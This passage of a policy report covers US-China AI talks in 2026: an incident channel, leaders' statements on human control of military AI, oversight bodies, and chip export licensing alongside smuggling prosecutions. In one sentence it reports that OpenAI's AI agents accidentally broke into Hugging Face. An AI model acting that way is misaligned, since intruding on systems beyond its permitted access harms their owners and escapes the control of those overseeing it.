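China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks didn't continue. The new dialogue has a better chance of lasting because it uses the trade mechanism, and Bessent and He meet regularly anyway. The disadvantage is that economic officials run it, and they don't test models or track terrorists.

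President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then confirmed the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

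The channel's usefulness depends on those details. They would determine, for example, whether Washington must share evidence with Beijing, and whether Beijing must answer, if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals. The channel could probably help most if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. An early warning might then prevent China from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

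A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two militaries had a line for such incidents.

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The article says only that they had "agreed to establish" the alert channel, and it mentions no protocol on non-state actors.

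Sharing test methods could serve the May goal indirectly. If Chinese developers tested whether their models could help with biological weapons before publishing the weights, they might withhold or weaken a dangerous model. But good tests of dangerous abilities also reveal information an attacker would want, so each side has a reason to share only its less sensitive tests.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

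Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, from trade to Taiwan. Xinhua doesn't say how much of the plan will concern AI.

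Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. A day later in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". The two statements are consistent if he objects to worldwide rules but accepts a deal between two countries. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

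On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, and they would first have to decide what counts as a major operation, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

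In an earlier, more specific agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The term "military decisions" is broader and could mean anything from launching a missile to choosing a supply route. Human involvement can also be minimal, since a commander who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay with people.

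By November the public discussion had moved from keeping models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, to how two governments would use AI themselves.

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If it took place, the two sides met the one clear deadline they had set in September. Neither seems to have announced any results by early December. Both had also promised to conclude a separate military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it was unfinished in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes slow progress partly to differences within the US administration. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami later in December.

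### How the two governments word it

| Subject | US wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
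| AI safety, after Shenzhen | "joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | A human involved in every major military operation | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |

The September texts match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference does little harm, because both sides clearly mean the same thing.

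The November statements differ in substance. The term "guardrails" suggests limits that someone has to respect, while "communication" can mean only talking. Xi's phrase about human control could refer to soldiers, runaway AI systems or both. Rivals that publish the same sentence can hold each other to it. Bessent's account of a private conversation gives Washington much less to cite if Beijing later gives a different account.

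Xi had come closest to the May idea during his September visit. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he said the countries should work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which could easily be read as a complaint about chip controls. Beijing may still see the two subjects that Greer kept apart as connected.

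### Who checks, and what they can see

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to see most federal agencies' records and can interview officials. It has less access to private companies, although it needed no company's permission for its covert chatbot test. GAO found weaknesses in products already on sale, but the test doesn't show how well CAISI does its job, because CAISI may never have checked whether those versions would help with explosives.

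An **inspector general** works inside a department and can read case files, emails and, with clearance, classified reports. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out why Megaspeed's listing took 17 months after the site inspection, or whether the planned joint effort with the intelligence agencies has started. No inspector general seems to have published a review of the commitments in the table. Inspectors general have limited protection from the president, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

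Congressional committees can demand documents and question officials in public. Their power depends heavily on who holds the majority, because the majority controls subpoenas. In 2026 Senators Warren and Cantwell, as senior members of the minority, could send critical letters about export controls, but Commerce could choose how much to answer. Senator Hassan will be better able to follow up GAO's findings once she chairs the homeland security committee.

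The H200 licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released are the most useful evidence on any of these subjects. They show how many chips were approved, which outsiders could not have worked out from public data. But they don't cover deliveries, so even a committee with access to confidential files may not learn how many chips were delivered.

The Congressional Research Service could not find out whether the White House had revised the DNA screening framework. The service advises Congress but has no power to demand an agency's files. If Congress's own researchers can't tell whether an agency has acted, a DNA supplier trying to follow the rules probably can't either.

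**Independent trackers** work from public material. NTI could read the DNA policy and identify the buyers it leaves out. C4ADS can search trade records, and Epoch AI can estimate how many chips smugglers have moved, but neither can see the intelligence that BIS receives. Trackers are good at noticing when a promised rule hasn't appeared but much less able to tell whether secret cooperation is happening, so someone who relies only on them might wrongly record an unpublicised success as a broken promise.

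The US-China talks have no comparable checker. Reporters can compare what each government publishes, as VOA did, but GAO can't inspect China's side and no international body has been asked to. The two governments could easily test the incident channel by holding a monthly trial call and announcing that it took place, without revealing anything about a real incident.

### Licensing chips while prosecuting smugglers

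Critics say the government's commitments contradict each other. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which included a conviction for smuggling H100s and H200s to China. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers there.

The government can legally license sales of a chip to China and still prosecute people who smuggle it there. A licence lets the government choose the buyer, set conditions and keep a record, and smuggling prevents all three. Some smuggling cases also involve chips that no Chinese company may buy, including the B200s allegedly inside many of the Super Micro servers.

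The charge is stronger as a criticism of policy. If such chips matter to modern armies, as prosecutors said, they matter whether or not their export is licensed. The approvals cover at least about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is at least a third more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Few of the licensed chips have arrived, but mainly because Beijing and Chinese buyers held back.

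The administration answers that it sells China only inferior technology. Trump said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go there and would accept sending none. He also said that if the United States refused to sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves". Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" by allowing nothing better than the H200. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

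These arguments are hard to reconcile. If China is many years behind, an H200 is much better than Chinese chips. And if Chinese companies order few H200s anyway, permission to buy them isn't stopping those companies from building their own chips.

A policy of selling only chips that are a generation or two old could be consistent. Trump seemed to have something like this in mind when, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. But the January 2026 rule sets fixed limits on performance and memory bandwidth and has no formula for raising them as technology improves. Exporters, prosecutors and Chinese buyers therefore have to guess when a banned chip will count as old enough to sell. Publishing a rule for this would also answer part of the criticism by showing that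 who may buy a chip depends on its age and not on the state of negotiations.

The administration has given people reason to suspect that negotiations with Beijing affect its export controls. Asked on 16 November about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." BIS put its remote-access rule on display the same day, so diplomacy didn't stop that measure. However, HeadTopics cites US media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips. Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays, and KJZZ describes Lutnick as favouring chip sales and Bessent as more hawkish. Bessent later played down the differences and said all officials were committed to following the president's instructions.

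On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. An exemption in BIS's new rule, which had taken effect the day before, makes it easier for American companies to equip data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. If Trump meant his statement literally, BIS will have to change the rule, but he gave no date and named no one to carry out the ban.
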